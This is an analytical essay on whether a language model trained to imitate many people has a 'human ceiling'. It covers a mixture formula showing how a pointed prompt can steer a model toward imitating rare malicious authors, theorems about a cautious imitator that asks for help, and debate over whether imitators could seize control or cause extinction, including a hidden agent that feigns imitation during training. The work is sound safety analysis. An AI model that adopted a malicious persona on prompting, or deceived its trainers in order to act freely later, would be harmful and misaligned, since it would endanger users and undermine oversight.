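# Which humans set the ceiling for a model trained on many people's behavior

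## What it means for an imitator of many people to have a human ceiling

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns a behavior by copying recorded examples of it. For example, an engineer might record many hours of human driving, then train a program to predict how the driver steered from what the driver saw. The people in the recordings are the *demonstrators*, and the program is an *imitator*. Its score depends on how closely its steering matches theirs, not on whether it reaches a destination. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are first trained the same way. Their demonstrators are the millions of people whose writing is in the training data, along with the characters those people invented.

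Some researchers think a pure imitator would be safe because it should do nothing a human would not do. This standard is easy enough to interpret for the driving program. But when a program copies millions of people, including swindlers and fanatics, someone has to specify which human the standard refers to.

### Learning by prediction

The simplest kind of imitation learning is called behavioral cloning. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) presents it as ordinary supervised learning. Each training example pairs a situation with the expert's action in it, and training looks for the program whose actions differ least from the expert's, on average over all the examples. Because the score is an average, a bad copy of something that happens once in a million examples barely changes it.

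For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, point out that next-token prediction is a special case of behavioral cloning. The network reads the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could follow. Training then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that define it, to make the token the author wrote slightly more probable. To produce text, the trained model draws a token from its probabilities, adds it to the text and predicts again.

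Developers call this stage *pretraining* and its product a *base model*. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, explains that guessing well how documents continue takes a great deal of knowledge. A model needs the method of long multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. To continue a quarrel on a web forum, it needs some representation of the people quarreling, including their goals and tempers.

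*Post-training* then turns the base model into an assistant. One part of this can be supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a smaller set of examples that developers have chosen. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning as relying mainly on imitation. Post-training can also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own attempts, something scores them, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A high-scoring attempt need not resemble anything a demonstrator wrote.

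An easier way to change what a base model does is *conditioning*, which means steering the model through its *context* with no further training. The context is everything the model receives before it acts. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training refines one of the many characters, or *personas*, that a base model can already simulate. They describe an early conditioning technique that put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question. The base model, still predicting text exactly as before, then produced a helpful answer.

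### Two ceilings

The argument for safety is that training pushes an imitator only to resemble its demonstrators, and a perfect imitator would be impossible to tell apart from them. So if no demonstrator would commit a certain act, a system that committed it would be a poor imitator, and better training should make the act rarer. Cohen and Hutter use this sort of reasoning in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to argue that imitation learning is unlikely to cause human extinction.

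The idea of a human ceiling often combines two independent claims. The *capability ceiling* is the claim that an imitator can do nothing more skilled than its demonstrators can. The *disposition ceiling* is the claim that an imitator will do nothing worse than its demonstrators would. A chemist may know how to make a nerve agent but be extremely unwilling to do it, while many people who would willingly poison a neighbor don't know how. A model could likewise exceed every demonstrator in skill and still be no more vicious than they are.

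The technical literature is mostly about skill. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines the field as copying the behavior of "1...N proficient agents" and refers to them collectively as "the expert". The learner is not in general meant to outperform this expert, though the paper lists methods that try. Treating the agents as one expert causes few problems when they are ten competent drivers, but with a million strangers it hides how much they differ, which matters most for disposition.

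Differences between demonstrators matter even for skill. Standard imitation learning algorithms treat all demonstrators as interchangeable and so learn the weaknesses of the poor ones, as Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) observe in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*. Their method estimates how good each demonstrator is in each situation and learns more from people where they are strong. It beat competing methods in 21 of 23 settings across robot control tasks, simple grid-world puzzles and chess, by an average of 7% in final reward. The resulting policy could outperform the best single demonstrator. So even without a reward signal, the best individual's skill is not a hard ceiling for an imitator, because it can combine the strengths of several people.

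### The mixture formula

The disposition ceiling needs a little algebra. Suppose that each document in the training data has a single author, and that the imitator is ideal, so that its predictions match the data exactly. Call the context c and some act a. Give every demonstrator a number i. Then

P(a | c) = Σᵢ P(i | c) × Pᵢ(a | c)

Here Pᵢ(a | c) is the probability that demonstrator i would do a in context c, and P(i | c) is the probability that i is the one acting, given that context. To get the imitator's probability of an act, take each demonstrator's probability of doing it, multiply by the chance that this demonstrator is the one on the page, and add everything up. The result is the *mixture*. The weights come from Bayes' rule:

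P(i | c) = P(i) × P(c | i) / Σⱼ P(j) × P(c | j)

P(i) is demonstrator i's share of the full training data, and P(c | i) is the probability that demonstrator i produces context c.

The formula originated outside debates about safety. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same equation, with a hidden "concept" in place of the demonstrator, to explain why a base model can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given two famous names, each followed by a nationality, and then the name Marie Curie, the model answers "Polish" because the examples point to a kind of document in which nationalities follow names. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) reaches a compatible result, that the prompt's role is to reweight the components of the mixture.

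In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) treated the components as authors. The experiment simulated an encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of people. One type believes a set of propositions A, another believes a different set B, and the third believes everything in both, contradictions included. Andreas generated 10,000 ten-sentence articles, each by one author, and trained a small network on them without labeling who wrote what. When the network then wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A author, 33% with a B author, and 36% only with an author who believed everything. By the fifth sentence of an article, a simple readout of the network's internal state identified the author type with 98% accuracy. Setting that state to the average for A articles made the network produce A propositions 89% of the time. The network had learned a set of authors and a way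 to infer which one it was continuing, rather than a single set of beliefs.

That example is a toy, but Andreas also describes a result on real text. Radford and colleagues had trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether the reviewer was pleased. It predicted whether separate film reviews were positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and forcing it high or low made the network write praise or complaints.

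Two consequences follow from the formula. The weights P(i | c) are never negative and they sum to one. Replace each demonstrator's probability of the act with the highest one found among all of them, and the sum can only go up, to exactly that highest value. Hence

P(a | c) ≤ maxᵢ Pᵢ(a | c)

A provable form of the disposition ceiling is that an ideal imitator is never more likely to perform an act than the demonstrator most likely to perform it in the same context. If nobody in the data would perform the act in that context, the imitator won't either.

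The other consequence is that in a *neutral* context, the imitator's probability of the act is the average of all the demonstrators' probabilities, weighted by their share of the data. A context is neutral if every demonstrator is equally likely to have produced it. P(c | i) is then the same for everybody and cancels out of Bayes' rule, which leaves each demonstrator with the weight P(i).

### Ten in a million

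Take a million demonstrators with equal shares of the data. Ten of them are malicious and would commit some harmful act half the time they had the chance. The other 999,990 never would. In a neutral context the imitator commits the act with probability

(10 / 1,000,000) × 0.5 = 0.000005

or 5 in a million. Someone who tested the model a thousand times would very probably see nothing. A company that ran ten million sessions a month would get about 50 harmful acts a month.

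Now suppose the context gives some evidence about who is writing, because a malicious author is 10,000 times likelier to write it than an ordinary one. The ten malicious demonstrators then have as much weight as 100,000 ordinary ones. Since there are 999,990 actual ordinary demonstrators, the malicious ones make up about 9.1% of the total weight, and half of that is about 4.5%.

| How much likelier the context is from a malicious author | Combined weight of the ten | Chance of the harmful act |
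|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (neutral) | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| 10,000 times | 9.1% | 4.5% |
| 100,000 times | 50% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 times | 90.9% | 45% |

The last column approaches 50% and goes no further, as the inequality requires. The ten people and the model are the same in every row.

A prompt can shift the odds by a factor of a million because independent pieces of evidence multiply. If each sentence of a context is ten times more likely to come from a malicious author, and the sentences are independent clues, four of them give a factor of 10,000 and six give a million. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result. Under their assumptions, the weight of every rival concept shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate in the prompt, until only one concept is left. Their theorem requires the concepts to be distinct enough to tell apart, and it requires the right one to have been in the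 training mixture, because no prompt can raise a weight of zero. Context can also make a malicious author less likely. A context that malicious people are ten times less likely to produce brings the chance down to 5 in ten million, which is roughly the purpose the fourteen polite conversations served.

If contexts occur as often as they do in the training data, the overall rate stays at 5 in a million, because contexts that indicate a malicious author are correspondingly rare. But users do not choose contexts in those proportions. If one in a thousand of the ten million sessions opened with the 10,000-fold context, those sessions would produce about 450 harmful acts, nine times as many as all the rest.

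### Which human

When people hear that a model will behave like a human, most seem to picture the typical demonstrator. In the example, the typical demonstrator has zero probability of committing the harmful act. The imitator's probability is above zero even in a neutral context, because it is an average over all the demonstrators, including the unusual ones. The difference is too small to notice in one conversation, but over ten million conversations it amounts to 50 harmful acts.

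The worst demonstrator sets the limit that the inequality guarantees. In the example, that limit is 50%, which is 100,000 times the neutral rate. Suppose the developer finds nine of the ten malicious authors and deletes their work. The neutral rate falls roughly tenfold, to about 5 in ten million. The maximum stays at 50% until the last malicious author's work is removed, because one person who would do it half the time is enough to set it. The deletion still helps, because a user now needs a context that is ten times stronger evidence of a malicious author to reach the same 45%.

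A model's *default behavior* is what it does in ordinary contexts, and the weighted average describes it fairly well. Its *behavioral range* is everything that some context, or some light further training, can bring it to do. The worst demonstrator bounds the part of the range that contexts can reach. This bound doesn't apply to further training, which can change the demonstrators and their weights.

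Someone hoping for a brilliant research assistant pictures the best demonstrator in the training data as the ceiling. A context can lead the model to imitate her if it looks enough like the opening of one of her papers. But she sets the ceiling on the model's general disposition only if the developer trained it on nobody else.

A group can also set the ceiling. An encyclopedia article or a statute has no single author, so for such texts the index i has to stand for a committee, perhaps one that argued for a year. The formula stays the same, but the capability ceiling becomes that of the committee with its year, which is much higher than that of one person writing alone.

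The formula supports the answer that the ceiling depends on the context. The other answers are special cases, since a neutral context yields the average and a sufficiently pointed one yields the worst demonstrator or the best. This complicates certifying a model as safe, because a stranger usually supplies the context.

### Imperfect copies

Everything so far assumed an ideal imitator, but real ones make mistakes, and Rohatgi and colleagues study how those mistakes build up. A model predicts each token from the text it has already written, so a small slip can affect later predictions, much as a self-driving car that drifts slightly off line soon faces a view of the road its demonstrators never saw. If the family of networks being considered contains one that matches the data exactly, more data drives the error toward zero, at a rate that need not worsen with the length of the text. If the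 family contains no exact match, which is plausible when the target is all the text on the internet, standard training can settle on a network whose error grows in proportion to length, even when the family contains a much better one. They prove that no training objective built by adding up token-by-token scores can avoid this in general.

An error of this sort has no particular tendency toward harm, but the inequality does not cover it because it isn't the behavior of any demonstrator. The guarantee for the well-matched case also averages over contexts drawn as they were in training, so it provides little assurance in the rare, pointed contexts where the example's harmful acts are concentrated.

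The inequality holds for whole sequences of acts only if the imitator keeps track of who is acting. For example, one demonstrator might write a threatening letter but never post it, while another might post any letter left on the desk but never write a threat. Neither would deliver a threat alone. An ideal imitator of the two wouldn't either, because once the threat is written, it would assign all the probability to the demonstrator who doesn't post letters. An imitator that picked one of the two at random at each step would deliver a threat one time in four. Andreas gives an example from a GPT-3 model, whose narrator never ate grilled cheese before his mother died but, two sentences later, remembers her always making it for him as a child. Models have improved greatly since 2022, but the proof still requires an imitator that never loses track of who is acting. The learner built by Beliaev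 and colleagues can beat its best demonstrator in roughly the same way, by deliberately combining different people's behavior.

*Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, a short 2019 post by Krueger, raises a more specific worry. People plan, so a program that copies their decisions well should end up with something like their planning process, though probably not an exact replica. Humans plan a limited distance ahead and want limited things, and the copy might reproduce the planning without those limits. Krueger was unsure how much weight to give this worry and allowed that the errors might be harmless. The mixture formula doesn't settle the question because it describes an imitator that copies without error.

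### What the argument covers in 2026

The leading models of 2026 are trained by more than imitation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists the training data as public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. Post-training followed, and the card includes a review of the model's conduct in reinforcement learning environments. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, attributes that model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

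The mixture formula still holds when some demonstrators are machines, but the maximum may then belong to a machine, in which case the ceiling is no longer human. The formula does not hold under reinforcement learning, which raises the probability of whatever scores well, whether or not any Pᵢ was above zero. GPT-6 Astra's 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is therefore not evidence about whether imitation alone could reach that score.

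The ceiling argument therefore applies directly to base models and to proposed systems that would be trained only by imitation. It applies less directly to today's assistants, but still has some relevance because post-training starts from a base model. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also notes that fine-tuning on human preferences commonly penalizes a model for straying too far from the one that imitation produced.

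## A theorem about imitating one demonstrator, applied to a crowd

The mixture formula assumes an imitator that already copies its demonstrators perfectly. A real imitator has to learn first, and it may do damage while learning. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed an imitator that starts out knowing nothing about its demonstrator. They proved that events the demonstrator would almost never cause stay unlikely even while the imitator learns. Unlike earlier proofs, theirs doesn't assume that the world restarts after each attempt, as it would if a driving program got a new car after every crash.

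The proof concerns a single demonstrator, but that demonstrator can be any rule for choosing actions, including a random one. A crowd can therefore count as the demonstrator, although the guarantee is then much weaker than it sounds.

### How the imitator chooses

The imitator begins with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Each model gives a probability for every action in every possible history. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predicted the action well gain weight. It doesn't update on its own actions, because they carry no information about the demonstrator.

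Next it picks a *top set* of models to take seriously. It ranks the models by current weight and keeps the nth one, πₙ, if

w(πₙ) ≥ α × [w(π₁) + … + w(πₙ)]

where α is a number the designer sets. Suppose four models have weights of 60%, 30%, 9.5% and 0.5%, and α is 0.01. The last model has less than 1% of the total, so it drops out, and the other three stay. A smaller α keeps more models in.

For each action, the imitator then uses the lowest probability that any model in the top set assigns to it. Suppose the three remaining models assign a harmful act probabilities of 0, 0.1% and 30%, and the only alternative 100%, 99.9% and 70%. The minimums are 0 and 70%, so the imitator never takes the harmful act on its own, takes the alternative 70% of the time, and asks the demonstrator to act the other 30%. A single model in the top set can therefore rule out an action by assigning it zero probability,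 but the imitator then has to ask more often. If the true demonstrator is in the top set, the imitator is never more likely to take an action on its own than the demonstrator would be.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with an employee of a high-end travel agency who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. For each booking, she decides whether the restaurant should have each of four features: plenty of vegetarian dishes, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialties, and a setting that looks good on Instagram. Clients like variety, so she says yes to each feature with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 pairs of client and feature, there are 3¹², or 531,441, possible demonstrators. A client quits once the bookings so far are more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's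 own.

The imitator ran with α at 10⁻¹⁴. At step 1,000 of one run, the models in its top set gave estimates from 11% to 44% for the chance of one combination for the second client (starred and photogenic, without the other two features), and the true figure was 22%. The imitator used 11%, and the probability this left unassigned added to its chance of asking the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. In most steps no client wants anything, so a fairer measure is the share of bookings it asked about, which was roughly 4%.

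### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 1 limits the questions. Let θₜ be the probability of asking at step t, |A| the number of available actions, and w the prior weight on the true demonstrator. Then the expected value of the sum of θₜ³ over the imitator's whole lifetime is at most

s = |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12)

An infinite sum is finite only if its terms approach zero, so questions become rarer, though they may never stop. The limit can be far higher than the number of questions asked. If all the models in the travel agency start with equal weight, s is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, while the imitator asked 487 questions.

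By Theorem 2, the true demonstrator stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, so the designer should set α far below w. In the travel agency, the chance that the true demonstrator ever drops out of the top set is at most about 5 in a billion.

The safety result is Theorem 5, which the paper calls Preserving Unlikeliness. Let B be some bad event in the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted the whole time. Let E be the event that the true demonstrator never leaves the top set. With the imitator running,

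P(B and E) ≤ t²s / ( log[t²s / 27p] − 3 log log[1 + (t²s)^(1/3) / 3p^(1/3)] )³

If the demonstrator would have been extremely unlikely to cause B, the imitator is unlikely to cause it too. But the bound shrinks slowly as p falls. Lowering p from 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰ makes the bound only about eight times smaller.

The theorem assumes that the true demonstrator is on the list of models, which is called *realizability*. It also needs a well-chosen α, since otherwise E may be improbable. The setting must also be *fair*, meaning that the environment responds to an action the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose it, and that the demonstrator's behavior doesn't depend on who chose the earlier actions.

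### When the demonstrator is a crowd

Suppose each question goes to a random member of the earlier crowd of a million, ten of them malicious. For the imitator, this crowd is equivalent to a single demonstrator who commits the harmful act 5 times in a million. The theorem applies only if the list includes a model of this combined demonstrator; models of the individual members are not enough.

The bound is relative to p, which is now the crowd's probability of the bad event. Even an imitator that learned perfectly would have a 5 in a million probability of the bad event. If the demonstrations are text, a sufficiently pointed context can raise p to 45%. In an environment that supplies such contexts, the theorem still holds but offers no useful protection.

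The veto rule does no better in the long run, even though 999,990 people would refuse. Each model in the top set is a guess about what the crowd as a whole does, so no individual member has a veto. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator's action probabilities converge to the demonstrator's, as long as the true demonstrator stays in the top set. After enough answers, all the surviving models predict about 5 in a million, so their minimum is also about 5 in a million. The imitator is cautious only where it is uncertain, and its uncertainty about the crowd, including the malicious members, shrinks as it sees more answers.

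Asking for help is also less safe than with one trusted employee, because the answer can be the harmful act. If 487 questions go to random members, the chance that at least one reaches one of the ten is about 0.5%.

Fairness is also hard to assume here. Strangers type things into a chatbot that they would never send to a travel agent. A malicious member of the crowd who knows that his answer will train a machine might answer differently from how he would act for himself.

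*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on the same imitator, explicitly allows the trusted demonstrator to be "randomly sampled humans". Its proposed safeguard requires trusting these people only to avoid the particular outcomes in question, and it works if they never attempt one. That is reasonable to assume of a few colleagues but less reasonable for a million strangers, because a single exception breaks the assumption.

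### Putting numbers in

In a very easy case, with two actions, one step, a prior weight of 0.5 and α = 0.01, s is 2 × 1,000,000 × 60, or 120 million. A bound on a probability is informative only when it is below 1, and this one drops below 1 when p is less than about e to the power −(t²s)^(1/3). The cube root of 120 million is about 493, so p has to be below e⁻⁴⁹³, or roughly 1 in 10²¹⁴. A person who would do the act once in a million chances is far too likely to do it for the bound to be informative, and no amount of observation could establish that any human is reliable enough to meet the threshold.

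The table repeats the calculation for other cases, always with two actions and with α at 2% of the prior weight.

| Prior weight on the true demonstrator | Steps | The bound is informative only if p is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 10^214 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 1 in 10^21,400 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 1 in 10^91 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 1 in 10^7,900,000,000 |

Longer horizons make things worse because the exponent grows with t^(2/3), so a thousand steps multiply it by 100. The last row shows the result for a list of a million equally weighted candidates. Cohen and colleagues suggest avoiding that case by pre-training, in which the demonstrator takes the first N actions and the resulting weights become the new prior. If about half of the rival models give almost no probability to each action the demonstrator takes, the weight on the true model nearly doubles every step, rising from one in a million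 to about a half in some 20 steps. If the rivals almost always agree with the true model and each differs from it at a different step, the weight barely rises.

Theorem 5's formula is much looser than the argument behind it. One step of the proof shows that, while the true demonstrator is in the top set,

P(imitator's side takes a) ≤ (1 + θ) × P(demonstrator takes a)

The imitator takes the action on its own no more often than the demonstrator would, and with probability θ it hands over to the demonstrator, who might also take it. Since θ can't exceed 1, a single step can at most double the risk. A one-in-a-million risk becomes at most two in a million, which is a useful guarantee. But the doubling compounds, and after 20 steps it has multiplied the bound by about a million, so the bound no longer rules anything out. Theorem 5 is a result about very long lifetimes. With the numbers above,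 its formula covers more than repeated doubling does only after about 360 million steps.

Neither bound covers the case in which the true demonstrator drops out of the top set. With α = 0.01 and w = 0.5, Theorem 2 allows a 2% chance of this over the imitator's lifetime, 20,000 times one in a million. Lowering α to 0.0000005 would reduce that chance to one in a million, but the one-step threshold in Theorem 5 would then be about e to the power −9.9 million.

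Cohen announced the result in 2021 in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, asked there whether the imitator could stay within a factor of 1 + ε of the demonstrator's risk, for some small ε. Cohen thought so but hadn't proved it, and was 75% confident that the weakness came from the proof technique rather than the algorithm. With a crowd as the demonstrator, even that stronger result would only limit the imitator's risk to slightly above the crowd's own risk of 5 in a million.

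### Weaknesses and objections

Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the choice of α as the main weaknesses. They concede that a computer model of a demonstrator will always differ somewhat from the demonstrator, and they have no general advice on estimating w, which the designer needs to set α. They find it plausible, but do not prove, that if the closest model on the list rarely causes certain bad events, the imitator will rarely cause them either.

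Koen Holtman, another commenter on the announcement, showed how the imitator can fail if α is too large. In his example, ten billion equally weighted models behave identically until a certain moment, when all but one act to kill the demonstrator. With α at 0.0001, the top set can hold only 10,000 models, so the one honest model is almost certainly outside it. When the moment comes, every model in the set agrees, and the imitator acts without asking the demonstrator. An α below one in ten billion fixes this, because the honest model stays in the set and its disagreement makes the imitator ask.

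Christiano's main objection was that the imitator might have to ask too many questions. He constructed a case in which it needs roughly as many questions as there are models on the list, and he guessed that the prior weight on a correct model of a human is below 2 to the power −10¹⁴. Cohen replied that ordinary observations would rule out at least half of the rival models at a time for a long while, so the number of questions should be closer to the logarithm of the number of models. Christiano answered that the argument then depends mostly on this step, which needs its own theorem. That seems right, and it matters more for a crowd, since a model of a million people's habits is presumably longer than a model of one person's.

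Another objection was that such an imitator cannot do much better than its demonstrator, so developers would drop it as soon as another method did. Cohen agreed, and described the work as a safe way to predict, with planning as a separate problem. The inequality that limits harmful acts applies to every action, including brilliant ones, so the imitator on its own can't favor the crowd's best move any more than the crowd does.

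### Relaxing the assumptions

Later researchers have weakened some of these requirements, usually by adding others. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) also lets the learner ask a mentor in a world without resets. It replaces the prior over demonstrators with the assumption that what the learner knows about one situation carries over to similar ones. Both the number of questions and the total shortfall relative to the mentor then grow more slowly than the number of steps, T. But if ten numbers describe a situation, the bound on the total shortfall grows as T^(21/22), so over a million steps the bound on the average shortfall per step falls only by about half, ignoring constants. The policies are also deterministic, which suits one consistent mentor better than a crowd whose members would act differently in the same situation.

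*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) does not assume realizability, but its algorithm relies on resetting the learner to states the expert visited. In *Learning When to Stop*, by Goel, Pei and Wang (2026), the imitator halts as soon as a small set of plausible explanations of the expert disagree. The paper's guarantees weaken gradually when no model matches the expert exactly, and for deterministic experts the data required grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. Experts who act at random, as a crowd does from the learner's point of view, are harder to imitate. Goel and colleagues prove that a learner confined to policies on its list can then need labeled examples in proportion to 1/ε³, where ε is the tolerated error, which is on the order of 10¹⁸ demonstrations for a tolerance of one in a million.

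## The argument that no human has ever taken over the world

The theorem in the previous section is useful only if the demonstrator is far more reliable than any person can be shown to be. Cohen and Hutter avoid this problem by arguing from history. To end humanity, they reason, an AI system would first have to gain enough control to leave everyone defenseless, and then cause or allow extinction. No human has ever had that much control, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that did both would be "an extremely poor imitation of any human". An advanced imitator should imitate people well, so they conclude that it would very likely not cause extinction.

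### Why the argument has force

The argument doesn't depend on people being kind. The historical record includes murderers and tyrants, and none of them ended humanity or controlled all of it. A model that accurately copied the worst of them would presumably do neither.

Better training should also make a model less likely to behave in ways no human would. Cohen and Hutter therefore think that anyone who predicts a catastrophe should explain in detail how the training goes wrong, and they rebut six such explanations.

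One of the six is Krueger's worry that a copy of human planning might lack human limits. They reply that a predictor has to account for all its data, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but plan perfectly in a few would be needlessly complicated. Even very thorough human work, such as agonizing for hours over the wording of a paper, looks nothing like seizing the world to guarantee a result.

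Another argument is that a network able to simulate human planning must contain a planner, which might pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that this planner only works out what a simulated person would do, and that nobody has shown why the network would carry out any other plan. They also consider a hidden agent that imitates well during training so that it can act freely later. They argue that such an agent would only approve the work of the part that does the imitating, so training should replace it with something more useful, but they admit that this argument isn't conclusive. The essay also covers models that continue stories about superintelligent machines, a case that depends on fiction in the training data.

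Most of these replies concern errors in copying. They don't help if an accurate copy would itself be dangerous, which depends on whom the model copies.

### How few is "very few"?

Cohen and Hutter's premise is that *very few* humans would accept extinction, but they conclude that a system that accepted it would be a poor imitation of *any* human. If ten people would accept it, the system would be a good imitation of those ten.

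Nobody has measured how many people would accept human extinction if the choice were theirs, but researchers have asked related questions. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad. Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, surveyed 12,250 people in four countries and grouped them by their responses to seven statements, such as "I think society should be burned to the ground". *What is malevolence?*, an essay on cruel and selfish personality traits, reports answers from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, combined 16 samples totaling 11,497 adults to estimate the prevalence of psychopathy, a personality disorder whose features include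 shallow emotions and a lack of remorse.

| Source | What the researchers measured | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues | Did not call human extinction bad | 22% |
| Arceneaux and colleagues | Fell in the group with the strongest desire for chaos | 3% (UK) to 10% (Canada) |
| *What is malevolence?* | Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | 17% |
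| *What is malevolence?* | Disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable | 12% |
| Sanz-García and colleagues | Psychopathy, averaged over all the tests in use | 4.5% |
| Sanz-García and colleagues | Psychopathy, by the standard clinical checklist | 1.2% |

These figures are probably higher than most people would guess, but none of them measures willingness to end humanity. People can tell a survey that extinction wouldn't be bad without being willing to cause it. The strongest chaos-seekers did tend to agree that they fantasize about a natural disaster wiping out most of humanity, but in that fantasy a small group survives to start again, and the respondent doesn't cause the disaster. Agreeing with any of the seven statements also counted toward chaos-seeking, so a careless respondent who chose a high number every time would have been classed among the strongest chaos-seekers.

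The psychopathy figures depend heavily on the test. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions earlier results as high as 21% in some groups. Many people who meet the criteria never commit a crime. But cruel people have reasons to hide their cruelty, and *What is malevolence?* argues that people usually underreport such traits.

*Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) argues that a population of roughly 8 billion almost certainly includes a handful of people who will come to see killing everyone as a solution. A handful might be one person in a billion, but if the true figure were one in a million, there would be 8,000 of them. The proportion is therefore probably very small, but it isn't zero. An imitator would almost never act like one of these people in a neutral context, but a prompt that resembled their writing could make it far more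 likely to. Such writing exists. The paper cites the manifesto of the Gaia Liberation Front, which describes humankind as a virus that someone must remove from the planet.

That leaves the claim that no human has ever gained total control, which really is true of everybody.

### Ability and desire

Cohen and Hutter published their essay in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Vasco Grilo had posted it in April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can. Matthew Barnett replied there that he agreed with the thesis but found the argument for it weak. He argued that nobody has taken over the world because nobody has been able to, which leaves "zero data" on what a person would do with the ability.

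Grilo answered that very few people would pursue that much power. Someone with $10 million has little reason to risk it for $10 trillion, because investing it would already make their family comfortable. People also tend to gain power gradually, so a good imitator should avoid sudden leaps. Since people want power partly to win praise, few would want a world with nobody left to praise them.

Barnett accepted that an imitator would probably value extra wealth less and less, as humans do, and so wouldn't take very large risks. But he thought people gain power gradually because they can't gain it quickly. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people would take $10 trillion without broad consent, assuming they could get it and keep it. He thought imitators were probably safe because he doubted that imitation would make them extremely powerful, though relying on a system's weakness seemed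 unsound to him in the long run.

Barnett seems right that no human has ever taken over the world. Something like 100 billion people have lived, so this is strong evidence about what one person can do. But almost none of them ever had the chance, so their failure is weak evidence of what they wanted. People who already had great power and could try for more are more informative. Hitler controlled most of continental Europe by 1941 and then invaded the Soviet Union. Juan Carlos I of Spain inherited a dictatorship and helped turn it into a democracy. A model that accurately imitates humans could resemble either man.

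People who gain this much power are not a random sample. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, argue that dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao were unusually narcissistic, manipulative and sadistic, and that people with these traits may be overrepresented among leaders because they are obsessed with power. This counts against Grilo's example, which is about an ordinary person who comes into money. Althaus and Baumann caution that it is difficult to judge the personality of dead people, and that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule went badly. Ideology and political instability may also explain much of the harm. They call the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen long-term risks fairly weak.

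The same dictators give some support to Grilo's point about praise, since they spent enormous resources on personality cults, which need living admirers. Their record suggests that some people would take total control if they could, and that most of those people would want subjects to rule. This is compatible with Cohen and Hutter's conclusion, which is about extinction, but not with a broader claim that an imitator would do nothing terrible.

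### People who wanted everyone dead

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, called the argument "extremely naive" in the forum discussion. He wrote that imitation could easily become an extinction risk if the people a model imitates want extinction or mass death, and he thought many do. His examples included radical environmentalists and religious extremists.

The best-known group of this kind is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. According to Kallenborn and Ackerman, its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that the cult had to bring about an apocalyptic war, from which he would emerge as a new Christ. After Aum failed to win seats in parliament, it turned to violence. It sought chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, as well as a device for causing earthquakes. In March 1995 its members released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. The cult plainly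 wanted a world war, so its failure to come close to starting one is evidence about ability rather than desire.

Kallenborn and Ackerman find three belief systems that could motivate a group to seek human extinction. Some people think a corrupt world must perish so that a better one can begin. Others want to remove humanity to save the rest of nature. The third is an extreme form of the view that only reducing suffering matters, although no violent group seems to have adopted it. Even some people who hold these beliefs don't want extinction. The radical environmental group RISE, for example, planned to kill nearly everyone and repopulate the planet with its own members.

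Kallenborn and Ackerman find it reassuring that harm on this scale is much harder for one person to cause than for a group. A group needs members who share the motive, and few ideologies can persuade several people that everyone should die. They judge that terrorists are extremely unlikely to destroy humanity in the near to medium term.

Grilo reassured Miller on different grounds, pointing out that leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so terrorists won't be training them. He also distinguished between calling for extinction and being willing to cause it alone. That distinction is sound, but the high cost of training doesn't rule out an easier route. If a model's training data already includes extremists' writing, an extremist may need only a prompt to make the model imitate them.

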